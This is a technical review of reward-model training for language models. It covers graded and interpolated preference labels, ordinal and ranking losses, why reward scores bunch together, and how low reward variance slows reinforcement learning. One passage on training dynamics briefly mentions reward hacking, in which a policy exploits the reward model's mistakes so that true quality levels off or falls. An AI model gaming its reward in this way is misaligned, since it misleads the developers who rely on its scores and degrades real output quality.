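| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

These are accuracies on RewardBench, which differs from the training data. On held-out pairs from the training collection, the differences were under one percentage point. Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from adding a third level, so a developer may not need very fine grades. The researchers didn't test systematically wrong grades, because they made every scale correct on average.

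When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell to 44% for Llama and 49% for Gemma, no better than guessing. A model can fit those labels perfectly by giving every answer the same score, an extreme case of score compression.

### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Ordinal regression doesn't require the developer to decide how far apart the grades are. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the reward model learns boundaries, or thresholds, between grades of preference while it learns the scores. The probability that a pair's grade is k or lower is

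P(grade ≤ k) = σ(threshold above grade k − score gap).

Suppose the threshold between "about equal" and "slightly better" is 0.5, and the threshold between "slightly better" and "much better" is 3. A reward gap of 1.5 gives an 18% chance of "much better", 55% of "slightly better" and 27% of a lower grade. If labellers rarely use "slightly better", training can move the thresholds closer together.

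The method was competitive with margins, weighted losses and fixed soft labels but did not always beat them. Its best version had the highest average score in seven of twelve comparisons across two tests, two datasets and three language models.

Fitting the thresholds afterwards worked less well than learning them together with the scores. On 448 held-out pairs with grades from −3 to 3, the model that learned both together had an average error of 1.06 grades. The researchers also fitted thresholds to the frozen scores of other reward models, and the best of these had an average error of 1.73. Fitting thresholds to frozen scores moves the boundaries between grades, but it can't correct score gaps that are in the wrong order.

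The method also tolerated small errors in the grades. When the researchers moved every label up or down one level at random, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. With completely random labels, it fell to 53.2%. Because the small errors went in both directions, the experiment doesn't test a consistent distortion, such as an S-curve. Learned thresholds can in principle adapt to one.

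Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, apply ordinal regression to single answers. They collected 186,000 answers from real chats and had a language model infer the user's satisfaction, on four levels, from the next message. For each of the three boundaries between levels, the reward model estimates the probability that an answer lies above it. The loss doesn't assume that the levels are equally far apart, but the final score does:

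score = 1 + P(above level 1) + P(above level 2) + P(above level 3).

Probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30 give a score of 3.05. Each boundary counts for one point, whether it separates outright rejection from a request for a correction, or mild interest from explicit praise. A developer who knew that one boundary mattered more could give it a larger weight.

After fitting a two-number correction to the score gaps, Peng and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 2.76% on pairs for their reward model, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier one. The two models were also trained on different data, so the loss may not explain the difference.

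### Smaller mistakes or a smaller scale?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that the ordinal model made fewer and smaller errors. It ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a reward model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. When the ordinal model was wrong, it scored the worse answer higher by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for the Bradley–Terry model. The paper presents this 87% reduction in the average margin as evidence of better calibration.

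The reduction in the number of errors is real, because rescaling the scores can't change their order. The smaller error margin is harder to interpret, because dividing all the Bradley–Terry model's scores by 7.6 would also cut its average error margin to 0.50 without correcting any rankings.

The ordinal model probably has a smaller scale because the researchers penalise large thresholds, which also limits the scores. Without the penalty, once the model places every training pair inside the right thresholds, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 keeps lowering the loss. In a run on another dataset with the penalty, scores on held-out answers settled at around 0 to 2 for preferred answers and −1 to −2 for rejected ones. They kept growing without it.

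The largest errors were about 20 for the Bradley–Terry model and 2.5 for the ordinal model, roughly five times the average error in both cases. We would also expect this shared ratio if scale accounted for most of the difference between the models' errors. A fairer measure would divide each model's error margins by its typical gap on correctly ranked pairs.

### Ranking the gaps

Kaufmann and colleagues use less information than a numerical grade but more than the order of two answers. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons by the strength of the preference and trains the score gaps to follow that order. For a group of comparisons with gaps Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, the probability that the first is the strongest is

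P(first is strongest) = e^(Δ₁) / (e^(Δ₁) + e^(Δ₂) + … + 1).

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. It always comes last, which pushes preferred answers above rejected ones. The method then removes the strongest comparison and repeats the calculation for the rest. With gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the first comparison has a 50% chance of ranking strongest.

Under reasonable assumptions, the order of all the gaps determines the spacing of the scores. If A beats B by more than B beats C, B is closer to C than to A. With many such comparisons, the scores can change little except by shifting or stretching the whole scale.

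The strength signal only has to be in the right order within each group. One labeller may take two seconds over an easy choice and another ten, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within each labeller's choices. In simulations, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61–83% of the data. Regression on the response times did worse than Bradley–Terry because it assumed the same relationship between time and strength for every labeller, when the relationship actually varied.

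On real preferences between texts, the result depended on the measure of preference strength. Ranking comparisons by how many labellers agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 3.0 points. Ranking them by labellers' stated strength of preference raised it by only 0.6, which could be chance, and response times were not useful. Random rankings also improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but not on RewardBench 2, so the ranking loss has some effect even without real information about strength.

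### Grades in the right order with the wrong spacing

Interpolated grades may well be in the right order but wrongly spaced. In the earlier example of a walking robot, a mixing weight λ of 0.25 gives an 8% chance of staying upright, 0.5 gives 62%, 0.75 gives 98% and 1 gives 100%. Squared error would still reproduce the even steps of λ, as would cross-entropy in its probabilities and Kim and colleagues' rule in its score gaps. These losses therefore preserve the spacing of the grades, including any errors.

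Ranking the gaps by λ would teach ResponseRank the wrong order of gaps, even though λ puts the four blends in the right order. The gap from 0.5 to 1 is twice as large in λ as the gap from 0.25 to 0.5, but safety rises by only 38 percentage points across it, compared with 54 across the smaller gap.

Such grades work only with losses that use the order of the blends and ignore the spacing. These include ordinal regression with learned thresholds, the plain Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of blends, and listwise ranking of the blends. RankMixup's ordering penalty is similar. Replacing grades of 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 5 and 6 makes no difference to any of them. If the developer also ranks only blends of the same two endpoints, a blend halfway to a typo never has to share a grade with a blend halfway to a medical hazard.

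This tolerance means that the spacing must come from somewhere else. With human preferences, it comes partly from how often people disagree. The mixing weight is computed by formula, so its labels contain no such disagreement. If a reward model can order every blend correctly, perhaps by detecting traces of the mixing, nothing in the labels limits the gaps between its scores. In the ordinal method, the penalty on large thresholds, which is unrelated to quality, would then largely determine the spacing.

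A reward model trained this way could be good enough for best-of-N selection, but a developer who wants to use it for reinforcement learning also needs judged grades for some real answers. The developer could fit an increasing curve from scores to those grades after training, which would keep the order and correct any distortion that all the answers share. But the poor results from fitting thresholds after training suggest that it is better to include the judged answers in training.

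## Why do reward scores bunch together?

A reward model can put answers in roughly the right order and still give them almost the same score. Bailleux and colleagues describe one that gave five explanations of the same pair of sentences scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. A person had written the first explanation, and the last was the sentence about penguins and umbrellas. Interpolated grades can narrow a model's scores, because most of them lie between the extremes, but bunching also occurs in models that never trained on a blend, including the one in this example.

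### Three problems called collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several problems, including bunching, in which different outputs get nearly equal scores. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a different problem, in which the reward model produces the same distribution of scores for every prompt, though the scores may be widely spread. A question about a capital city has right and wrong answers, so its scores should gather at the two ends of the scale, while a request for a story should produce many grades in between.

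The cause is the ranking loss. When a judge has ranked several answers to a prompt, training maximises the sum over all pairs of

U(better answer's score − worse answer's score),

where U is an increasing function. For the Bradley–Terry loss, U(gap) = log σ(gap). Nothing in the sum depends on what kind of prompt it is. A network flexible enough to choose every score freely will therefore arrive at the same set of scores for any prompt with the same number of answers. These are the best sets for five answers when scores must lie between 0 and 1.

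| U(gap) | Best answer | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap | 1 | 1 | anything | 0 | 0 |
| log(gap) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
| −1 / gap | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 |

Song and colleagues propose choosing U according to the prompt, which greatly reduced the problem in their experiments. A developer might use the first row for factual questions and the last for stories. Labels equal to λ have a similar defect by design, since they run from 0 to 1 for every prompt.

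The third problem arises when the policy comes to write nearly the same answer every time. Its rewards then become nearly equal, however good the reward model is. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a related failure, preference collapse, and attributes it to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. A developer can check whether the policy or the reward model is causing the bunching by scoring a fixed set of varied answers. If those scores are still well spread, the cause is the policy.

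Some papers use "reward collapse" more loosely. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses it to mean that a model's reasoning becomes very short and its accuracy falls. A penalty on the length of wrong answers caused this within 800 training steps, even though it was only one thirtieth the size of the bonus for short correct answers. *DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a fault in labels. It grades each step of a solution on whether the step is correct and whether it is likely to lead to the right answer, then multiplies the two grades. If both grades must be 0 or 1, a 0 for either makes the product 0, whatever the other grade is. With soft labels, which allow grades in between, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 still differs from 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so here soft labels prevent bunching.

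### How blending narrows the labels

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a set of labels is. If half of the real answers are good (label 1) and half are bad (label 0), the mean label is 0.5. Every label is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.5² = 1/4.

Ordinary mixup pairs answers at random. The two labels in a pair are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

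variance of blended labels = 1/4 × average of (λ² + (1 − λ)²).

The bracket equals 1 − 2λ(1 − λ). When λ comes from Beta(α, α), the average of λ(1 − λ) is α / (2(2α + 1)), which gives

variance of blended labels = 1/4 × (α + 1) / (2α + 1).

At α = 1 the labels keep 2/3 of their original variance. However large α is, they keep more than half.

The grading scheme pairs only good answers with bad ones, so the label is λ itself, and its variance is

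variance of λ = 1 / (4(2α + 1)).

At α = 1 the variance is 1/12, a third of the original 1/4. Random pairs keep more of the variance because half of them join two good answers or two bad ones, and those blends still have a label of 1 or 0. The table gives standard deviations, the square roots of these variances, which are in the same units as the grades.

| Labels | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
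| Plain good or bad | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random pairs | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Good–bad pairs | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

Plain labels have the largest variance possible on this scale because they all sit at its ends. Intermediate grades always have less, even when people assign them accurately, so a smaller variance is not a fault in itself.

### How averaging narrows the scores further

Squared error is lowest at the average label, so a model trained to minimize it gives all the blends it can't distinguish their average λ as a score. Suppose all mixing weights are equally likely and the model can detect only whether the good or the bad answer dominates a blend. Blends dominated by the bad answer have an average λ of 0.25 and the others average 0.75, so the model will give only those two scores, although the labels run from 0 to 1.

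In general, if the model predicts these averages correctly,

variance of scores = share of the labels' variance that the model can explain × variance of labels.

In the example, the scores have a variance of 1/16, so the model explains three quarters of the labels' variance of 1/12. If it explained only half, its scores would have a variance of 1/24 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

Averaging also narrows the scores of models trained on plain labels. A model that explained half the variance of plain labels would have scores with a variance of 1/8, half the labels' variance of 1/4. If a model trained on interpolated grades explains the same share of its labels' variance, its scores have a third of the variance of the plain-label model's scores, the same ratio as between the labels themselves.

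A reward model that relies on a shortcut can give widely spread scores to blends but bunched scores to natural answers. If the model infers λ exactly from the seams in spliced text, its scores on blends have the full variance of 1/12. A natural answer has no seams, so the model can infer only that λ is 0 or 1. If it has learned nothing else, its best estimate is 0.5 for every natural answer. Measuring the spread of scores on natural answers to one prompt is therefore a better test than measuring the spread on blends.

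### When real answers keep their spread

Narrower labels don't always mean narrower scores on real answers, because blending narrows the inputs too. Take a model that fits a straight line to one feature of an answer, such as how many of the question's points it covers. The slope of the best line is

slope = covariance of feature and label / variance of feature,

where the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. Mixing random pairs multiplies both quantities by (α + 1) / (2α + 1), so the slope stays the same. This is why mixup has no effect on linear least-squares models, as Carratino and colleagues prove for any number of features.

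The proof covers random pairs. With good–bad pairs, the slope can fall if the feature is a noisy guide to quality. Suppose the feature averages 1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At α = 1, the results are as follows:

| | Plain labels | Random pairs | Good–bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of feature due to quality | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Variance of feature due to noise | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
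| Slope | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Average score of real good answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Average score of real bad answers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Good–bad pairs reduce the useful variation by two thirds but the noise by only one third. The feature therefore predicts the label less well, and the gap between the scores of real good and bad answers shrinks from 0.50 to 0.33. Without noise, the slope would be 1/2 in all three columns, and real good and bad answers would score exactly 1 and 0. Interpolated grades can therefore cause bunching even in the simplest model, but they don't always.

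### What changes in a neural network

Developers usually discourage large weights in a network by adding a penalty to the loss. In linear regression with such a penalty, according to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, mixup shrinks the data relative to the penalty. Their formula overstates the effect, since it implies that even blends have no variance at all when they keep half of it, but the direction is right. For a single feature, the slope becomes

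slope = covariance / (variance of feature + penalty).

Suppose the feature is 1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, and the penalty is 0.1. With plain labels, the slope is 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45, so real good answers score 0.95 and bad ones 0.05. With good–bad blends at α = 1, the covariance falls to 1/6 and the variance to 1/3, but the penalty stays at 0.1, so the slope falls to 0.38 and the scores become 0.88 and 0.12. In this linear model, the extra shrinkage can reduce error when data are scarce, so a narrower range of scores may be worth accepting.

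Another difference is that language models typically rescale their internal vectors between layers. Suppose the average vector is zero and the network rescales every vector to the same length. Moving a good answer's vector a quarter of the way towards zero then doesn't change what the later layers receive, but mixup still lowers its label from 1 to 0.875. The unmoved answer produces the same rescaled vector, so it will also score about 0.875. Actual blends also change the vector's direction, which makes the size of the effect hard to predict. The effect doesn't occur in some simpler networks, because their output shrinks in proportion to their input.

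The noise in the blends can also bring scores closer together, because it discourages abrupt changes in a network's output. According to an approximation by Carratino and colleagues, with squared error the noise acts as a penalty that grows as the slope near an example departs from the slope of a straight-line fit. A linear model can match that line and incur no penalty. But if quality jumps at one point, as when a developer fixes the last bug in a program, a network's output has to rise steeply there and stay almost flat elsewhere. The penalty makes the rise gentler, so a working program and a nearly working one get closer scores.

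Manifold intrusion, which Guo and colleagues describe as a form of underfitting, can also bring scores closer together. Suppose a blend labeled 0.6 reads exactly like a real answer labeled 1. If the two are equally common in the training data, the model minimizes squared error by scoring both 0.8.

How well a network recovers the endpoints varies a lot between datasets. In the original mixup experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that error on real training images rose with α. On CIFAR-10, this error could stay very low even when the network trained only on even blends, but on ImageNet it rose significantly. The error counts images assigned to the wrong category, so it doesn't measure bunching directly, but the results suggest that a developer can't assume a network will score the unblended endpoints correctly.

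### When the answers really are alike

Scores can also be close together because the answers are about equally good. A policy's answers to one prompt usually share most of their content, while the interpolation endpoints may be an excellent answer and a useless one. The choice of endpoints determines how much of the scale the policy's answers occupy.

Suppose people would rate an excellent answer 100, a weak but relevant one 70, gibberish 0, and a policy's answers between 80 and 88. If the bad endpoint is gibberish, an accurate reward model scores the policy's answers from 0.80 to 0.88. If the bad endpoint is the weak answer, an accurate model scores the same answers from 0.33 to 0.60, a range more than three times as wide.

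Closer endpoints give finer grades within the range of answers the policy produces. But they leave the reward model with no examples of anything worse than the weak answer, so a developer would probably want some distant pairs as well. The developer can't tell from the range of scores alone whether it is too narrow, because a range of 0.08 is accurate if people see little difference between the answers.

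### Measured spread

Bailleux and colleagues measured how much of the intended spread remains after training. They divided the standard deviation of a reward model's scores by that of the grades in the data. A ratio of 1 means the scores are as spread out as the grades.

| Loss | Spread ratio | Rank correlation with grades |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.089 | 0.512 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.124 | 0.547 |
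| RankNet (pairs) | 0.341 | 0.682 |
| ApproxNDCG (whole list) | 0.523 | 0.721 |
| ListNet (whole list) | 0.920 | 0.920 |

The paper reports identical figures for three of these losses on two different networks, so some of the figures may come from only one network. The grades came from templates, so the table shows how strongly scores can bunch without interpolation.

Squared error does lead to cautious predictions near the middle, as Bailleux and colleagues say, because it favors predicting the average grade. But this effect can't account for a spread ratio of 0.089. If a model predicts the average grade correctly, its spread ratio equals its correlation with the grades. A correlation of about 0.5 should therefore give a ratio of about 0.5, and the actual scores were nearly six times narrower. Stretching them would have lowered the squared error, so training had not minimized it.

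The comparison with ListNet supports this. ListNet uses a softmax to turn the grades and the scores for a list into two sets of probabilities, then compares them. Its loss is lowest when the gaps between scores equal the gaps between grades, and the same is true of squared error. Both losses therefore have the same ideal spread, so the difference in spread must come from training, for example from the learning rate or from stopping too early. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the score gaps in correctly ordered pairs widen, so it doesn't push scores together either.

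Robot reward models trained on elapsed time, which involve no blending, give conflicting evidence about interpolated labels. Training on time labels alone left Robometer's scores for successes and failures close together. In the Event2Reward experiments, however, time labels widened the range of predictions, which was almost zero without them.

### Image scorers

Reward models for image generators often give very similar scores to pictures made from the same prompt. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that two widely used models, CLIPScore and HPS-v2.1, give closely bunched scores to pictures with similar content and miss subtle differences between them. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its description, and HPS-v2.1 predicts which pictures people prefer.

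The evidence consists of example pictures with their scores, not a measurement over many prompts. Small differences in raw scores are also hard to interpret, because each model has its own scale. A difference of 0.01 could be large for a model whose scores run from 0.30 to 0.40 across all prompts and trivial for one whose scores run from 0 to 1. It would be useful to compare the spread within a prompt with the spread between prompts, and with how much people think the pictures differ. Sun and colleagues say the scores bunch together because the scorers can't distinguish similar pictures well enough. They don't connect the bunching with interpolated labels.

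### Language-model judges

Language models that grade answers directly also tend to bunch their scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had several of these models rate answers one at a time, then checked whether the answer people chose got the higher rating. Ties were very common on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Chosen answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
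|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |

When Llama did give different ratings, it favoured the chosen answer 87% of the time, so its ratings were informative for the pairs it could separate. InternLM's figure was only 55%, little better than guessing. According to the paper, most answers look strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with, so ratings cluster near the top of the scale.

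In other tasks, the ratings gather in the middle of the scale. *MAGIC* (2025) found that essay scores from the model Gemma 3 12B stayed near the average, while people used the full range. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines the same tendency in models that score patients on clinical scales.

Part of the apparent compression may be a statistical effect. If researchers group essays by one person's scores, the top group includes some essays that scored too high by chance, and an unbiased second rater will score that group lower on average. The bottom group will rise for the same reason. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when one person rated an essay a full level higher than another essay, a second person rated it only half a level higher on average. The language-model judges compressed the scale further. People put 25.4% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5,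 while each of the five judges from one model family put at most 9.3% there on any trait.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also looked for compression beyond this statistical effect. On essays from ENEM, a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000, judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by 278 points. Clear compression remained in two of four other essay sets. A third showed none, and in the fourth the judges spread their scores more widely than people did. Compression is therefore common among judges but not universal, so a developer has to check for it on each task.

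These judges are language models following instructions to give a rating, so mixing weights don't explain why their scores are compressed. The compression still matters to developers who replace λ with a judge's grades because λ is unreliable. Those grades may order the blends better than λ does but occupy only part of the scale. A curve fitted to some human grades can spread them back out, but it can't separate two blends that the judge graded the same. For those, the developer needs a finer scale or a direct comparison.

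## Does a narrow spread of scores slow or distort later training?

A narrow spread of scores can slow later training because reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores. It can also distort training, because noise in the scores or the penalty for drifting from the starting model may then outweigh real differences in quality.

### Reward variance

The spread that matters here is the one among answers the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure it with the reward variance. For one prompt, this is

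reward variance = average of (score − average score)²,

where each answer counts as often as the policy writes it. It also equals half the average squared gap between two randomly drawn answers. The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another, because the two write different answers.

If a policy wrote Bailleux and colleagues' five explanations equally often, their scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 would have a variance of about 0.00014. If each explanation had instead scored the midpoint of its intended range, from 0.85 for the gold one down to 0.15 for the nonsense, the variance would have been 0.063, about 460 times as large.

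*MLLM-as-an-Annotator* (2026) shows that a reward of 1 or 0 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that pass. The variance is 0.25 when half the answers pass, 0.09 when 90% pass, and zero when all pass or all fail.

Low variance weakens training because the update for a prompt is

update = average of (score − average score) × (direction that makes the answer more likely).

If all the scores are equal, every term is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the update is at most a constant times the square root of the variance. For the five explanations, that limit is about 21 times lower with the bunched scores than with the intended ones.

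A narrow spread also affects where training ends up. With a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each answer its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy starts by writing two answers equally often. If the better answer leads by 0.8, the final odds in its favour are about 3,000 to 1. If it leads by 0.02, they are 1.22 to 1, so the policy still writes the worse answer 45% of the time however long it trains.

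### A lower limit on training time

Razin and colleagues prove that raising the policy's average reward by a chosen amount takes at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to any measure of reward, including the true quality that the reward model is supposed to represent. The constant depends on the size of the increase, the drift penalty, the maximum length of an answer, and how strongly the policy's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

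Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance makes both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives small. The higher derivatives matter because they control how fast the gradient can change. Without a limit on them, a small initial gradient could grow quickly once training begins. With them small, the gradient stays small for some distance from the starting policy. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. In theory, the policy's outputs could also become much more sensitive to its weights during training, which would offset the low variance, but the experiments suggest that this doesn't happen.

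A reward model can rank all answers perfectly and still train the policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove this in a simplified setting where the policy stores a separate number for every possible answer. An almost completely inaccurate reward model can train the policy much faster. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, and a reward model gives an excellent one a high score but ranks the other 99 backwards. It orders only 2% of pairs correctly, yet it quickly trains the policy to write the excellent answer, provided the policy already writes it occasionally.

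### Accurate scores, slow training

Razin and colleagues tested this on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used scores from a reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They then trained five reward models on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had labelled. The pairs came from the policy itself (on-policy outputs) for some prompts and from an existing dataset for the rest. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by narrowing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

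| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| True reward, gaps narrowed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

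The perfectly accurate model with narrowed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.940.

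The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. It comes from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be perfectly accurate with a narrow spread of scores. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models.

The variances can be compared because the researchers first put all the reward models on the same scale. Without that step, a difference in variance could reflect only a difference in scale, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

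High variance is an advantage mainly early in training. If training with a learned reward model continues long enough, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall, because the policy starts to exploit the model's mistakes (reward hacking). In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance for every starting policy also produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

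None of this affects best-of-N selection. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method, however narrow the spread of its scores.

*Learning from Failures* (2026) supports the link between variance and improvement in a different training method. In controlled tests on small policies, the gain over an ordinarily fine-tuned policy grew with the variance of the reward.

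### When the penalty outweighs the reward

Low variance can also change what a policy learns. Wang and colleagues trained language models on tasks that take several turns, such as planning puzzles and web navigation. They sorted the prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured how much of each update came from the reward and how much from regularization (the drift penalty plus a bonus for varied output). The reward part grew steadily with variance, while the regularization part was about the same in every group. Regularization therefore dominated the update for the prompts with the least variance.

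Regularization acts in the same way on every prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that too many such updates cause "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning still looks varied but hardly depends on the problem. The usual check measures how varied the outputs are for a single prompt, so it does not detect this.

### Dividing by the spread

Many developers use a training method that removes the effect of scale. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's push is

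advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Sun and colleagues show the danger with two groups of four pictures, scored by CLIPScore.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider scores | 0.360 | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.390 |
| Narrower scores | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.368 | 0.369 |
| Advantage in either group | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

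In the first group, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.0112. The best picture is 0.015 above the average, so it gets 0.015 / 0.0112 = 1.34. In the second group, it is only 0.0015 above the average, but the standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so the result is the same.

This would be harmless if the scores were exact. Suppose instead that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. Neighbouring pictures in the first group are then almost never in the wrong order, while any two neighbours in the second have a 24% chance of it, yet both groups change the policy equally strongly. GRPO thus prevents narrow scores from producing weak updates, but it also magnifies noise.

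Sun and colleagues' method, SLAS, drops the division by each group's standard deviation. It raises the difference between an answer's score and the group average to a power above 1, keeping the sign, and then rescales the results over the whole batch. With a power of 2, for example, an answer 0.015 above the average gets 100 times the weight of one 0.0015 above it, before the rescaling. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, the large image generator FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.67 after training with SLAS and 0.54 after training with a standard GRPO method. For a smaller generator, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51.

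The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping the division. The power also changes the spacing between scores. Under a power of 2, an answer three times as far above the average gets nine times the push. That may be a good way to suppress noise, but it would distort a reward model's scores if their spacing was already accurate.

### Do finer grades help?

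Finer grades can distinguish answers that a pass-or-fail reward treats as equal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, make this argument for rewards that check whether a picture matches its description. They split the description into K yes-or-no questions and use the share answered "yes" as the grade. The pass-or-fail reward is 1 only if every answer is "yes". Among pairs of pictures that satisfy different numbers of questions, it puts this share in the right order:

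2q(1 − q) / (1 − sum of the squared probabilities of satisfying 0, 1, …, K questions),

where q is the chance of satisfying all K.

Suppose there are four questions, and the chances that a picture satisfies 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them are 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 10%. Among pairs of pictures that satisfy different numbers of questions, the pass-or-fail reward orders 0.18 / 0.76 = 24% correctly and gives both pictures the same score in the rest. The graded reward orders all of these pairs correctly if the questions capture everything in the description, the reward model answers them correctly, and satisfying more of them always makes a better picture. The last assumption resembles the one behind λ and can fail in the same way when one fault ruins the whole picture.

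In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to give these grades scored 0.684 on ViVerBench, a test of judging pictures, compared with 0.672 for one trained to give pass-or-fail verdicts. The difference is small, and the test measures how accurately a model judges, not how well a policy learns from its judgments.

Finer grades don't usually increase reward variance. For a given average, a reward between 0 and 1 has the highest variance when it is always 0 or 1. *OmniDiagram* (2026) treats the lower variance from averaging several graded checks as an advantage because it steadies the updates. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues, because averaging removes some of the noise in the scores, and losing that variance is helpful, unlike losing the variance that comes from real differences between answers.

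Partial credit helps most clearly when every answer to a hard prompt fails. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward then provides no training signal. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. In about 70% of its training steps, every attempt in the batch scored zero, so the update was also zero. With partial credit, an attempt that gets close to a solution can score higher than one that makes no progress.

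That extra spread can come from parts of the output other than the verdict. *SEVA* (2026) adds up separate rewards for features such as format, supporting evidence and the final verdict, so the total varies as long as one of them does. Early in training, much of the variation came from evidence errors and from format errors, which occurred in 28% of outputs. A policy can learn from such a reward without its verdicts improving.

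Partial credit can also reinforce failed outputs. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct. In one example, the model preferred the wrong solution and received −1, but its group averaged −1.125, so GRPO made this wrong verdict more likely. In an early batch, 18% of all outputs were failures reinforced in this way. A pass-or-fail reward avoids the problem because a failure can never score above the group average. *CoRPO*'s fix is to compare each score with the higher of the group average and a fixed threshold for correctness. When Garg and colleagues trained on programming problems, the fix lowered average accuracy on programming from 67.1% to 65.5% and raised it on mathematics from 60.2% to 61.7%.

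Garg and colleagues also compared two scales for the model's ratings. One used whole numbers from 0 to 10, which they call a 10-point scale, and the other used only −2, −1, 1 and 2. The reward depended on the difference between the two solutions' ratings. The model judged each test pair 16 times.

| | 10-point scale | 4-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, same kind of problem as in training | 37% | 56% |
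| Average accuracy, other problems | 50% | 53% |
| Correct at least once in 16, same kind of problem | 85% | 83% |
| Correct at least once in 16, other problems | 82% | 82% |

The coarse scale made the model's judgments much more consistently correct but didn't increase the share of pairs it could judge correctly at least once. Garg and colleagues suggest that small amounts of partial credit had weakened the updates on the finer scale. However, the ratings were the trained model's own output, so changing the scale changed its task as well as its reward. This makes the result weak evidence about how finely a separate reward model should grade, but it shows that more levels aren't automatically better. The earlier experiment with grades that were correct on average is consistent with this, since most of its benefit came from adding a third level.

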